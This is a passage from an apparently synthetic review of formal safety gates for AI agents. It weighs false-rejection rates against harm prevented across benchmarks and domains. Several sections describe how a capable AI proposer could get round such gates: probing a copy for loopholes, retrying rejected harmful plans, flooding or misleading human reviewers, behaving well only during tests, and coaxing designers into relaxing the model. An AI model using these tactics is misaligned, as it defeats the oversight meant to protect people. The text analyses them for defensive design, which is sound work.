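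Other defences also reduce the number of tasks agents complete, by amounts that vary with the setting. CaMeL restructures the agent around capabilities, which are labels that record where data came from and how the agent may use it. Yu and colleagues report that agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL in its main configuration and 84% without it. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. The defence was the same in principle each time, so much of this variation probably reflects how well each model can work within it.

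Progent has a language model write a new policy for each request. Yu and colleagues report that its developers found task success fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks with their smaller model, task success fell from 79.2% to 62.5%, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. With the NOMOS gate, task success was 70.8% and no attacks succeeded, but there were only 16 banking tasks, so the difference in task success could be chance. Yu and colleagues were also testing their own system, with policies they had written for these benchmarks. They have published the rules but not the program that applies them.

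### Refusing because the evidence is too weak

Zheng and colleagues also built a controller that chooses which checks to run before each action. They calibrated it to keep unsafe actions below a chosen share of all tasks. Without a gate, the agents completed 55.7% of tasks safely and took an unsafe action in 44.2%. With a 5% target, the controller reduced unsafe actions to 1.9%, completed 38.2% of tasks safely and passed 31.4% to a person. Safe automatic completions therefore fell by nearly a third, although a person might still have approved some of the lost actions. The unsafe share was higher, at about 5%, among the tasks that the controller completed automatically.

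When the target risk was 1% or 2%, the controller passed practically everything to a person. It did so because the researchers had set aside only eight types of task for calibration, too few to show that the risk was that low.

Unfamiliar domains had a similar effect. For each of the four task domains, the researchers calibrated the controller on the other three and then tested it on that one. In two of the four tests, it still completed about 45% of tasks safely. In the other two, the calibration failed and the controller referred every case to a person. Unfamiliar kinds of fault could be more dangerous. With two of these, the controller didn't become more cautious and took unsafe actions in 16% and 26% of tasks, despite its 5% target.

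High stakes can also make the available evidence insufficient. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of their problem, and a remembered shipping address can illustrate it. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the agent can check it for free with a source that is right 90% of the time. If the source confirms the address, the chance of an error falls to about 1.2%. If the source contradicts it, the chance rises to 50%. The best decision depends on how much a misdirected parcel costs compared with a refusal:

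- If the parcel costs less than twice as much as a refusal, the agent should send it without checking, because even a contradiction would not make refusing worthwhile.
- If it costs between 2 and 82 times as much, the agent should check the address and send the parcel only if the source confirms it.
- If it costs more than 82 times as much, the agent should refuse without checking, because even a confirmed address would be too risky.

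In the last case, the gate refuses even though the address is probably right and a check is free. A more reliable source would raise the limit, and a perfect one would remove it. A formal gatekeeper has a similar problem if even the best evidence available to it can't bring the risk below the harm threshold.

### How a learned guardrail compares

Some developers use a trained model as a guardrail, without explicit rules. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests such guardrails on agents that operate a desktop computer. The guardrail receives the user's request, the state of the screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. It blocks the action in the last two cases. The best guardrail classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. Its false rejection rate can't be calculated from this figure, because labelling an unrelated action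 unsafe counts as an error even though the guardrail blocks the action under either label.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also modified 45 ordinary tasks so that each had a tempting unsafe shortcut. Without a guardrail, an agent completed 28 of them safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail, it also completed 28 safely, and the number of unsafe completions fell only to 15.

### The results side by side

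The table shows each gate's effect compared with the same or a similar agent without it.

| Gate and tasks | How it decides | Tasks completed, without → with gate | Harm, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Fixed rules | 32.4% → 47.6%, no rule broken | 66.3% → 2.6% of database changes |
| Same, retail | Fixed rules | 41.0% → 47.8%, no rule broken | 30.8% → 6.9% of database changes |
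| Same, travel | Fixed rules | 75.0% → 70.0% | 10.0% → 3.6% of attacks |
| Same, banking | Fixed rules | 79.2% → 70.8% | 46.5% → 0% of attacks |
| Same, office work | Fixed rules | 87.5% → 65.0% | 7.3% → 0% of attacks |
| Same, Slack | Fixed rules | 90.5% → 14.3% | 70.5% → 0% of attacks |
| CaMeL, main configuration | Capabilities | 84% → 77% | No successful attacks with some models |
| Zheng and colleagues, full atomic guard | Exact check of present state | 79.2% → 81.0%, safely | 20.8% → 0% of trials |
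| Same, controller with 5% target | Calibrated choice of checks | 55.7% → 38.2%, safely | 44.2% → 1.9% of tasks |
| Wu and colleagues, household robot | Logical deduction | 56.8% → 77.3% | 11.9% → 0% of plans |
| Wang and colleagues, ToolSandbox | Estimated probabilities | 68.2% → 73.9% | 66.7% → 0% of cases |
| Same, AppWorld | Estimated probabilities | 35.5% → 28.0% | 18.9% → 7.9% of cases |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, desktop | Trained model | 62.2% → 62.2%, safely | 37.8% → 33.3% of tasks |

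Figures within a row are comparable, but figures in different rows often are not. Some rows count a task as completed only if the agent broke no rule, while others count it even if the agent broke one. Harm can mean a broken rule, a successful attack or a damaged database, and the harm rates have different denominators. The ToolSandbox rate leaves out harm from the agent's own errors in choosing an action. When Wang and colleagues include those errors and count all cases, 7.0% still end in harm with the gate.

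The ungated agents also differ greatly in how often they break the rules. This may partly explain why the gate raised success on the airline tasks but not on the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, where there was no attack to stop and the gate could only hinder the agent.

Three of these rows have direct false rejection rates, which are 0% in ToolSandbox, 20% for the household robot and 29% in AppWorld. The household rate is per task and the other two are per action, so the AppWorld rate would have a larger effect on a task that needs several actions.

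The gates worked best when a few recorded facts, such as an approval in a database, settled whether an action was acceptable. They reduced useful work most when the agent had to act on something it had found itself, and when the gates' developers had little data from the same kind of task.

### What carries over to open settings

The benchmarks leave out many of the conditions that should cause refusals in open settings. Their gates don't have to account for rival theories of how the world works, as in the exploding-bandit experiment, or find difficult proofs, as in the verified-code benchmarks. Most of the gates check whether certain facts hold now and don't predict what will happen after the action. For example, a gate can allow an email because the user named the recipient, whatever the recipient then does with it.

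These tasks also come with a written policy, and even that is hard to turn into working rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off their compiler's checks, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not work. One of the retail rules would have blocked every tool, including those for verifying the customer's identity, until the agent had verified that identity, so no conversation could have got past that step.

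The checks catch errors of this kind without any data on how the rules behave, but they missed another faulty rule, for a telephone company. The policy said to make sure that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the rule prohibited requests for payment while a bill was overdue. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that the ungated agent had completed successfully. Yu and colleagues discovered this by replaying recorded conversations, which a designer won't have for a kind of action that no agent has taken before.

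Even the finished rules cover only part of each policy. The compiler drew them from six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retailer's twelve. If no rule covers an action, it passes, whereas a strict formal gatekeeper would reject it.

The agents also choose from a short list of tools, each with a known purpose and known inputs. A rule can refer to "the recipient" because the payment tool has a field for one. The same rule would be much harder to apply to an agent that writes its own programs, because a payment could be hidden anywhere in the code. Most of the tasks are short, and Zheng and colleagues tested only one proposed action at a time in their main experiment.

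In the main test of VIRF, people had checked the description of the home. Wu and colleagues also built a system that produces such descriptions from images, with 76.3% accuracy on their test scenes. When they introduced contradictions and gaps into the description, VIRF asked a question in every case instead of going ahead. That is the safe response, but a robot that relied on its own perception might interrupt its owner constantly.

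A gate that predicted consequences would also need a world model for text settings, such as websites and conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to build such models. In structured text games, trained models predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time, although errors still add up over many steps. Li and colleagues note that open text settings are more ambiguous and that an action there rarely has a single correct outcome, so a sound model would have to allow for many possible outcomes.

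More capable agents might avoid some of these refusals. Most of the tests used fairly small models, and a better model would probably propose fewer actions that break the rules. It could also find an acceptable alternative more often after a refusal. But it would still have to open the colleague's link to summarise the article, and the Slack rule would still block that.

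## What lowers the rejection rate without letting more harm through?

An operator can always reduce false rejections by raising the harm threshold, but the gatekeeper then passes more harmful actions. A trade-off curve plots the false rejection rate against the false acceptance rate at each threshold. The table uses invented numbers to show three points for a gatekeeper before and after its designers improve the world model.

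| Harm threshold | Old model: safe actions refused | Old model: harmful actions passed | Better model: safe actions refused | Better model: harmful actions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Raising the old model's threshold tenfold cuts false rejections from 30% to 10% but increases false acceptances from 1% to 5%. Only the better model lowers both error rates. At the original threshold, it cuts false rejections to 10% and false acceptances to 0.5%.

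Making a gate stricter may add little. Zheng and colleagues tested language-model checks, each of which can be compared with a gate that refuses at random and wrongly rejects just as many safe proposals. The share of unsafe proposals that passed was 13 percentage points lower than with the random gate for the most lenient check, and 12 points lower for the strictest. The stricter check therefore stops more unsafe proposals mostly by rejecting more safe ones.

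The curve also depends on the proposer. Suppose a gate wrongly passes one in 10,000 harmful plans chosen at random. An AI system that could try a million harmful plans on a copy of the gate would find about 100 that pass, and it could submit only those. Bengio and colleagues list how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator as an open problem. A remedy that gives the proposer more attempts or more information about the gate could therefore look good in tests with an ordinary proposer but increase harm with a more capable one.

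### Retries and counterexamples

Suppose a gate falsely rejects 2% of safe proposals, and an AI system has two safe ways to do a job. If the errors are independent, the gate rejects both proposals only 0.04% of the time. But if both errors come from the same gap in the model, the gate rejects both proposals 2% of the time, so trying the second one doesn't help.

Retries also help harmful proposals get through. If the gate passes 1% of them, independently each time, a system that makes ten harmful attempts gets at least one through about 10% of the time. Blind retries can therefore let more harm through, just as a looser threshold would.

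A counterexample makes retries more efficient by showing the proposer what went wrong. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) measured this on the repair of small programs that work with true-or-false values. Each time the verifier rejected a candidate, it returned an input on which the candidate gave the wrong answer. The repair agent then tested other candidates on that input itself and skipped those that failed. This cut the average number of calls to the verifier from 1,094 to about 10, and the agent found the same repairs as it did without counterexamples. Counterexamples can prevent refusals due to a deadline, but they don't enlarge the set of actions that the verifier can approve.

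Language-model agents make less use of feedback. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, put a gate with formally verified decision rules around customer-service agents built on five Qwen models. In one version, a refused agent received only a notice that its call had not run. In the other, the notice also included the broken rule and a hint. The added detail reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the gate, it was 72.7%. Neither version let through any call that the rules forbid, so the extra recoveries didn't come from a looser gate. Recovery was rare partly because some of the refused actions would have been wrong in any form.

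A gate can also search for a way to correct a call it refuses. When the researchers replayed the refusals, a search program found a provably acceptable edit for 88 of the 252 caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits sent a refund to the original payment method. The 88 refusals were only about 5% of all 1,613 policy refusals. The agents never received the edits, so their effect on task success is unknown. Designers also have to specify which edits preserve the user's intent. Otherwise the search might replace a refused payment of £70 with an acceptable one of £40 that leaves a bill partly unpaid.

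Agents rarely complete a task after a gatekeeper has repeatedly rejected their attempts for the same reason. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), agents could revise a proposal after a language-model verifier rejected it. In 28 conversations, the verifier rejected three attempts in a row for the same reason, and the agent completed the task in only one of them. The system with a planner and verifier also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the agent alone.

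*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that refusals are rare in an agent's training data, so each one puts the agent in a less familiar situation. Its mistakes could then grow with the square of the number of steps rather than linearly. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis.

A more capable proposer might use a series of counterexamples to find a harmful plan that the gate's model omits, since each one reveals a danger that the model includes. Limiting the number of retries reduces this risk, but the system has to refuse the action once the limit is reached. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, the system ran the third attempt even if the verifier had rejected it, to keep the conversation going. A proposer that knew this could get any action through by repeating it.

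### Gathering information before acting

If the gate blocks an action because the model is too uncertain, a safe test may resolve the uncertainty. In the earlier grid example, a gate with α = 0.01 blocked the discharge of home batteries because one theory, with a probability of 2%, predicted that a faulty software update would disconnect many of them. Suppose the operator first asks ten randomly chosen batteries to discharge for a minute. All ten will respond if the update is good, but there is only a one in ten chance that they all respond if it is faulty.

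After a successful test, the probability that the update is faulty is about 0.2%, so the gate discards the theory that it is faulty and approves the schedule. With the test, the gate approves every schedule with a good update and 10% of those with a faulty one. Raising α to 0.05 instead would have led the gate to approve every schedule, whether the update was good or faulty.

A small-scale test is itself an action that the gatekeeper has to approve. Discharging ten batteries for a minute can't overload a power line, but some actions have no safe small version. For example, an AI system can't safely test the effects of publishing a dangerous method by showing it to ten strangers.

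Reading the current state of a system is often the safest test. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies agents that receive an unclear error message and don't know whether their action took effect. An agent that tries again may send a customer the same message twice or record an invoice twice. When the software around the agent checked what had happened before any retry, duplicates fell sharply and task success remained high. The check can still fail if it reads outdated or incomplete information.

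A capable proposer shouldn't control the test. If it could run the battery test 20 times and report only a success, even a faulty update would pass at least once 88% of the time, assuming independent results. The gatekeeper therefore has to choose the sample and see every result. Even this isn't enough if the proposer can make the batteries behave well only during the test.

### Learning from a mentor

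Where no test is safe, a mentor can demonstrate what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that relies on such a mentor. Like the worst-theory gate, the agent considers only the most probable world models, taking enough of them to cover a share β of its posterior. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these models.

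Such an agent might never try anything new, so at each step it can let the mentor choose instead. It samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove three results:

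- In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero.
- For any event in a broad class that has not yet happened, the agent never causes it for the first time, with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*).

Here *w* is the prior of the true world model, and *c* is a measure of how *w* compares with the prior of a model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts no reward ever again. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.1, β must be at least 0.999995 for a 95% guarantee.

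The third result covers every event in the class, so the designers don't have to define the harmful one. But the class also includes useful events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not do something new, however valuable, unless the mentor has done it first. It can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½, the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time.

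Demonstrations should therefore reduce refusals of ordinary actions much more than refusals of unprecedented ones. The proofs also assume that the agent's set of models includes both the true world and the mentor's actual policy. They put no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and the calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models.

Later work replaces the posterior with a measure of similarity. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that copying what the mentor did in a similar case adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two cases. It proves that even with this assumption, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the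 agent can ask less and less often while the total extra risk of catastrophe falls towards zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor on average. The guarantee improves slowly when situations have many features. With *n* numerical features, the limit on the agent's average shortfall after *T* steps shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). Reducing that limit tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps with one feature, and 10^22 times as many with ten. Real agents may learn much faster than this worst-case limit suggests.

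When the proposer is capable, the gate's measure of similarity becomes its weak point. A harmful action might resemble the mentor's demonstrations in every feature the gate measures and differ in one it ignores.

### Refining the model where refusals cluster

Designers can lower the rejection rate by improving only the parts of the world model that cause wrong refusals. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 safe actions, 300 of them because the model allows two groups of batteries to fail together. Evidence that they rarely do so would reduce the false rejection rate from 5% to 2%. To find which parts to improve, designers can group refusals by counterexample and check whether each outcome could really occur. If it couldn't, they add just enough detail to the model to exclude it.

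The LeanGuard experiment suggests that refusals cluster. Two of its 45 rules were stricter than the written policy and accounted for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls, so relaxing them to match the policy would have prevented almost a tenth of the refusals. These faults were in the specification, but the same method of finding and correcting the sources of refusals applies to a world model.

Language models can do some of the refinement. *PAT-Agent* (2025) describes a system that writes a formal model and uses a separate program to check whether the model gives the results the user expects. If it doesn't, the system revises the model using the counterexample. It stops after five rounds because further rounds brought little improvement. Li and colleagues describe a similar method for world models written as computer programs, in which a language model corrects the program when it produces errors.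 Neither method guarantees an over-approximation, because a program can run without errors and still leave out a real danger.

Refinement will also gradually loosen the gate if designers respond only to complaints, because users complain about false rejections while false acceptances may go unnoticed. Designers can test each revision on known harmful actions to see whether it lets more of them through. They also need independent evidence about the world, because a capable proposer could submit many harmless actions of one kind until the designers relaxed the model for that kind, and then submit a harmful one.

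### Referring unclear cases to people

If an AI system proposes 10,000 actions a day, the gate refers 5% of them to people, and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 25 hours a day. That would require five people, if each can concentrate on reviews for five hours a day. A million actions a day would require 500 people.

The benefit depends on the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose 5 of the 500 actions referred each day are harmful, and reviewers approve 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the harmful ones. They would then approve about 470 useful actions a day and one harmful action every two days. A higher threshold that passed all 500 would allow about 25 more useful actions a day, but ten times as many harmful ones.

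Reviewers could save time by writing rules to fill the gaps in the specification that cause referrals, instead of judging each referral separately. If ten gaps cause all 500 daily referrals and each takes an hour to fill, the reviewers would spend ten hours once instead of 25 reviewer-hours every day. But the new rules would also approve actions that no reviewer has seen.

Users can do some of the approving themselves by confirming their own transactions. In LeanGuard, a confirmation covers one exact action and works only once. The researchers also tested the gate on simulated apps with nobody available to confirm actions, where the agent could read data but had no permission to change anything. The success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, it stayed at about 75%. The experiment did not measure how much of the loss confirmations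 would recover.

People are also easier to deceive as reviewers than as mentors. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous plan they would never have thought of. A capable proposer could write a misleading explanation, or submit so many unclear cases that reviewers have only seconds for each. The gate can help by describing the action from its contents, as LeanGuard does for confirmations, instead of passing on the proposer's account. This doesn't help if the reviewer can't understand what the action would do.

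### Redesigning the available actions

Some actions are hard to verify because the tool behind them can do almost anything. When Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard against attacks on the simulated apps, 13% of the blocked calls used tools whose effects the gate couldn't determine, such as general shell commands. A designer could replace a shell with a set of narrow tools, such as one that only restarts a named service. The gate could then determine what each call does, but the agent couldn't take any useful action that the tools don't cover.

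Drafts and staging areas let an agent prepare its work before any of it takes effect. Suppose a report takes 40 edits and one act of publication. If the gate has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each action, independently, and the agent has no fallback, it finishes 44% of its reports. If the edits happen in a private draft, the gate can approve them all while staying just as strict about publication. Only publication then carries the 2% risk, and the agent finishes 98% of its reports.

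If each payment is capped at £50, the gate can prove that a payment will lose at most £50 without knowing whether the supplier is honest. But 1,000 such payments could lose £50,000, so the total needs a cap too. LeanGuard counts an amount as spent as soon as the agent sends the payment, so the agent can't spend the same allowance again while the result is unknown.

An undo function can make other actions reversible, as version control does for edits. For example, a system might keep deleted files for 30 days so that someone who notices the mistake in time can restore them.

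Limits of this kind should hold up better against a capable proposer than predictions of harm do, because enforcing them doesn't require understanding its plan. A bank can enforce a £50 limit whatever the payment is for. But the proposer can still look for errors in the software that enforces the limit, or cause harm through an action the designer left unrestricted. For example, LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it can't block harmful text. In customer service and travel, attacks that work through the agent's words succeeded in 30.2% of cases with the gate and 41.0% without it. An agent that can only write drafts can likewise mislead the person who reads them and decides what to send.

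## In which domains could rejection rates stay tolerable?

A gatekeeper could work well for one kind of task and be useless for another. Six features of a domain should make its refusals easier to tolerate:

- Known dynamics: if engineers can predict closely what an action will do, the model's range of outcomes is narrow and fewer safe actions appear to break a limit.
- A short, stable specification: fewer clauses give fewer chances of a wrongful refusal, and designers have time to correct the faulty ones before the rules change.
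- Reversible effects: the gate can approve an action without proving anything about the distant future.
- A safe fallback: a refusal costs some value but doesn't cause harm.
- Many acceptable alternatives: if the gate refuses one plan, another may do the same job.
- Cheap retries: the AI system can look for that other plan quickly and at little cost.

Known dynamics, a short specification and reversible effects mainly reduce the number of refusals, while a fallback, alternatives and retries mainly reduce the loss from each one. The table rates eight domains on all six factors. Its ratings are rough, and even the measurements come from gates that lack some part of a complete gatekeeper.

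| Domain | Known dynamics | Short, stable specification | Reversible effects | Safe fallback | Many alternatives | Cheap retries | Likely false rejections | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software and hardware | Yes | Sometimes | Before release | Usually | Yes | Yes | Low | Measured on small programs; argument for hardware |
| Electricity-grid balancing | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often | If time allows | Low, except near limits | Measured in one simulation |
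| Supply chains | Partly | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Argument |
| Tool calls under a company policy | For recorded facts | Usually | Partly | Usually | Sometimes | Yes | Low to high | Measured in simulated tasks |
| Clinical-trial design | For the statistics | Partly | Before enrolment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low for statistics, high for medical risk | Argument |
| Biological design | Rarely | No | Not after release | Usually | Often | On a computer | High for new designs | Argument |
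| Open-web tasks | No | No | Partly | Usually | Often | Yes | High | Argument and one related measurement |
| Conversation and persuasion | No | No | No | Usually | Yes | Yes | Very high | Argument |

### Software and hardware

Software comes closest to having all six features. The rules of a programming language determine what a program does, developers can test a copy without affecting anyone, and the old version usually keeps running if the gate rejects a new one. An AI system can also revise a program and its proof for a few dollars. Results for small programs are encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 eventually proved all 1,007 correct programs in the VeriContest tests, although the benchmark had left out the programs that were hardest to prove.

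Engineers have verified some larger systems by hand. Ammann's 2026 thesis cites a DARPA programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines. One was a helicopter with people on board. The programme shows that verified software can be useful outside the laboratory, but it doesn't provide a rejection rate.

Rejecting a software update does more harm when the old version is dangerous. If attackers are already exploiting a security flaw in it, every hour without the new version adds to the damage. Rejecting a chip design only delays production, while a fault in a finished chip may be permanent, so chip manufacturers could reasonably accept more false rejections than software developers could.

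A proof about software also covers less than people may want it to. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing itself. Similarly, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes proofs about AI-written code and containment among the promising methods, but says current techniques can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. A low rejection rate for programs is therefore weak evidence about how a gate would perform on everything else the AI system does.

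### Electricity grids

Electricity grids have well-understood physics, a short list of limits and an existing schedule to fall back on. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured false rejections directly in a simulated local network with 26 solar installations whose output the operator had restricted. Each request was to release some of that output. A gate used a computer model of the network to check that no voltage would rise more than 5% above normal.

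With accurate data, the gate refused 3% of the safe requests. It also approved 3% of the unsafe ones, although none of those exceeded the limit by more than half a percentage point. A formal gatekeeper would need a safety margin to stop those requests, but a margin of half a point raised the false rejection rate to 51%, and a margin of one point raised it to 100%.

These rates are so high because Xia deliberately placed every safe request within one point of the limit. The model's typical error was 0.08 points, so a margin of 0.25 points, about three times that, might be enough. With that margin, the gatekeeper would refuse roughly a fifth of these safe requests. If they were spread evenly over the five points below the limit, it would refuse about 5%.

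More accurate measurements also reduce false rejections. Xia tested a stricter gate that checks each request against readings from four independent meters. It refused 56% of the safe requests within 0.25 points of the limit, but only 1% of those more than 0.75 points away. When the meters' fixed error fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the overall false rejection rate fell from 36% to 9%.

Well-understood physics does little to keep rejection rates low if the gate's records are wrong. When the records listed some switches in the wrong position, Xia's first gate detected that its data were inconsistent and refused all the safe requests. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a similar gate for grid commands from language models. This gate guarantees only that no command breaks the limits in its model, and only if the data are accurate. The paper concludes that real use would require conservative margins.

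A refusal leaves some solar power unused, but a smaller release may be acceptable. Three Claude models acting as proposers often chose a smaller release themselves. In 23 safe cases without a gate, they released 68% to 76% of the requested power. Adding the stricter gate reduced this by at most four percentage points, so the models' own caution held back more power than the gate did.

Adjusting the output of solar panels is easier to check than some other grid actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that methods with theoretical guarantees are hard to apply to grids because many actions are discrete and have a huge number of combinations. An operator who reconnects lines can't always make the change slightly smaller to pass the check.

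### Supply chains

ARIA has funded a startup called HASH to study supply chains, with a focus on medicines. HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, argues in a post for Ink & Switch that supply chains suit a gatekeeper because they are complex but have a structure that engineers can write down. HASH models them with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token might be a batch of vaccine, and the places might be a factory, a lorry, a warehouse and quarantine. In an extended version, each token also carries quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. A verifier can then search for forbidden outcomes, such as a spoiled batch reaching a clinic.

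Suppose a vaccine shipment is late and its container is warming towards the permitted limit. The AI system could let it continue, pause it in cold storage, change its route or send replacement stock. If the gatekeeper rejects one of these options, the system may still be able to use another. The rules are also fairly concrete. For example, nobody may deliver a batch that has failed a quality assessment or still needs one.

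Concrete rules can still be too strict. One of HASH's rules is that the AI system must never choose an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach. Suppose the current route has a 1% risk but will deliver the vaccine after it expires, while a faster route has a 1.5% risk and will deliver it in time. The rule would forbid switching to the faster route.

For HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies. Three of the obstacles they found would probably cause refusals:

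- Much of the data is missing, incomplete or locked inside individual machines, so the model would have to allow for wide ranges.
- Planners keep important knowledge in their heads, including when they can bend a rule. A gate that has only the written rules would refuse those exceptions.
- Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share data, so the model may say little about what they will do.

Rejection rates would also depend on how far ahead a system plans. HASH acknowledges that a system for planning factories five to ten years ahead could only estimate the probability of meeting its requirements under different assumptions. A strict gate would therefore suit rerouting a lorry tomorrow much better than deciding where to build a factory. HASH reports no rejection rates, so the "moderate" rating for supply chains is based on these arguments.

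### Tool calls under a company policy

Tool calls have been measured more than any other domain except software, and the results vary widely. Gates refused few safe actions when recorded facts were enough to show whether an action was safe, but one rule stopped the Slack agent from finishing most of its ordinary tasks.

Translating a policy can also change what it permits. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a banking rule that requires the agent to eventually file a report if a transaction exceeds $10,000. A run-time gate can't enforce "eventually", because the agent could always file the report later. The designer could require the report before the transaction, but the gate would then refuse legitimate transactions whose reports would have been filed an hour later. A deadline after the transaction would avoid those refusals, but the gate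 could no longer stop the transaction if the report was never filed.

Other rules depend on uncertain classifications, such as whether a document contains personal information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation without assuming that a classifier's errors are independent. Suppose an agent wants to send five documents, each with at most a 1% chance of containing personal information that the classifier missed. The chance that at least one does could be as high as 5%. If the policy allows 2%, the gate refuses, although the true chance could be 1% if the same error affects all five. The agent could still send one or two of the documents, or ask a person to check them.

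### Clinical trials and biological design

Ammann's thesis lists clinical-trial design among the domains where AI with safety guarantees could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Parts of this work seem well suited to a gatekeeper. Suppose the specification limits the chance of declaring a useless drug effective to 5%. An AI system proposes to analyse the results at five evenly spaced points and to stop as soon as one analysis is significant at the 5% level. Repeated analysis raises that chance to about 14%, so the gatekeeper correctly rejects the design. If the AI system tightens the level for each analysis to about 1.6%, the overall chance falls back to 5% and the design passes. These error rates are predictable because the trial assigns patients at random.

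The risk to patients is much harder to bound. To be 95% confident that a drug causes a serious side effect in fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, researchers need to observe about 3,000 people taking it and see no cases. Early trials exist to start gathering such evidence, so a gate that required it in advance would reject all of them. A more realistic gate would check the statistics and leave the medical risk to an ethics committee.

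Gatekeeping is also easier in some parts of biology than in others. HASH describes a system that recommends settings for manufacturing a medicine, such as temperature, pressure and mixing speed, and refuses combinations outside the validated limits. Most good settings should pass, but the gate would also refuse an unusually productive combination that nobody had validated.

Designing a new protein is harder because researchers often can't predict what it will do in the body. An AI system can easily generate thousands of candidates, so the gate could reject 99% of them without much loss if one good candidate passed. But generating more candidates doesn't help if every good one has the property that the gate forbids. The gene therapies that fail the virus test have this problem, because they all have to enter human cells.

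### The open web, conversation and Ammann's limits

Websites change without notice, no specification covers them all, and a purchase or a public post may be hard to undo. No study seems to have measured a formal gate's false rejections on the open web. The Slack test comes closest, because its agent had to follow links that the user hadn't named, and web research consists largely of such steps. A gate could let an agent read and summarise public pages freely if the agent had no private information to leak and couldn't post or buy anything, but that would rule out tasks such as booking a trip.

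Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics. She considers it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety seems intractable. She also considers it less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out.

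For example, a model based on a charity's past appeals might predict fairly well how much 100,000 recipients of a new appeal will give in total, but it can't predict whether one particular recipient will give away next month's rent. A gate that limited total complaints might pass the appeal, while one that required proof that no recipient would be harmed would reject it.

A strict gate on conversation would probably have a false rejection rate close to 100%, since it would have to prove something about how each person will react. The designer could allow only approved messages, which would work for appointment reminders but not for advice. Declining to answer is usually a safe fallback, but not when somebody asks how to treat a severe allergic reaction.

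Ammann also intends the approach only for AI systems that are powerful enough to be dangerous to interact with directly but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that can do this could find ways to cause harm that even a good scientific model leaves out. The rejection rate might stay just as low, but the gate's approvals would no longer be reliable.

### Do many narrow applications add up to wide use?

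Ammann argues that narrow applications could still have a wide reach. Each would need its own world model and specification, but the same general workflow could produce all of them. Developers could also reuse a model and specification when they replaced the AI system, which would spread the cost of building them over time. ARIA (2025) had a similar plan, in which early demonstrations would serve as a proof of concept and encourage others to repeat the results in many fields.

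The argument is strong for tasks that stay within one field. If engineers build good gatekeepers for 50 industries, AI systems could do valuable work in all 50. Some applications could also have value beyond their direct output. Ammann expects verified software and better-protected infrastructure to make it harder for criminals or rogue AI systems to cause large-scale damage.

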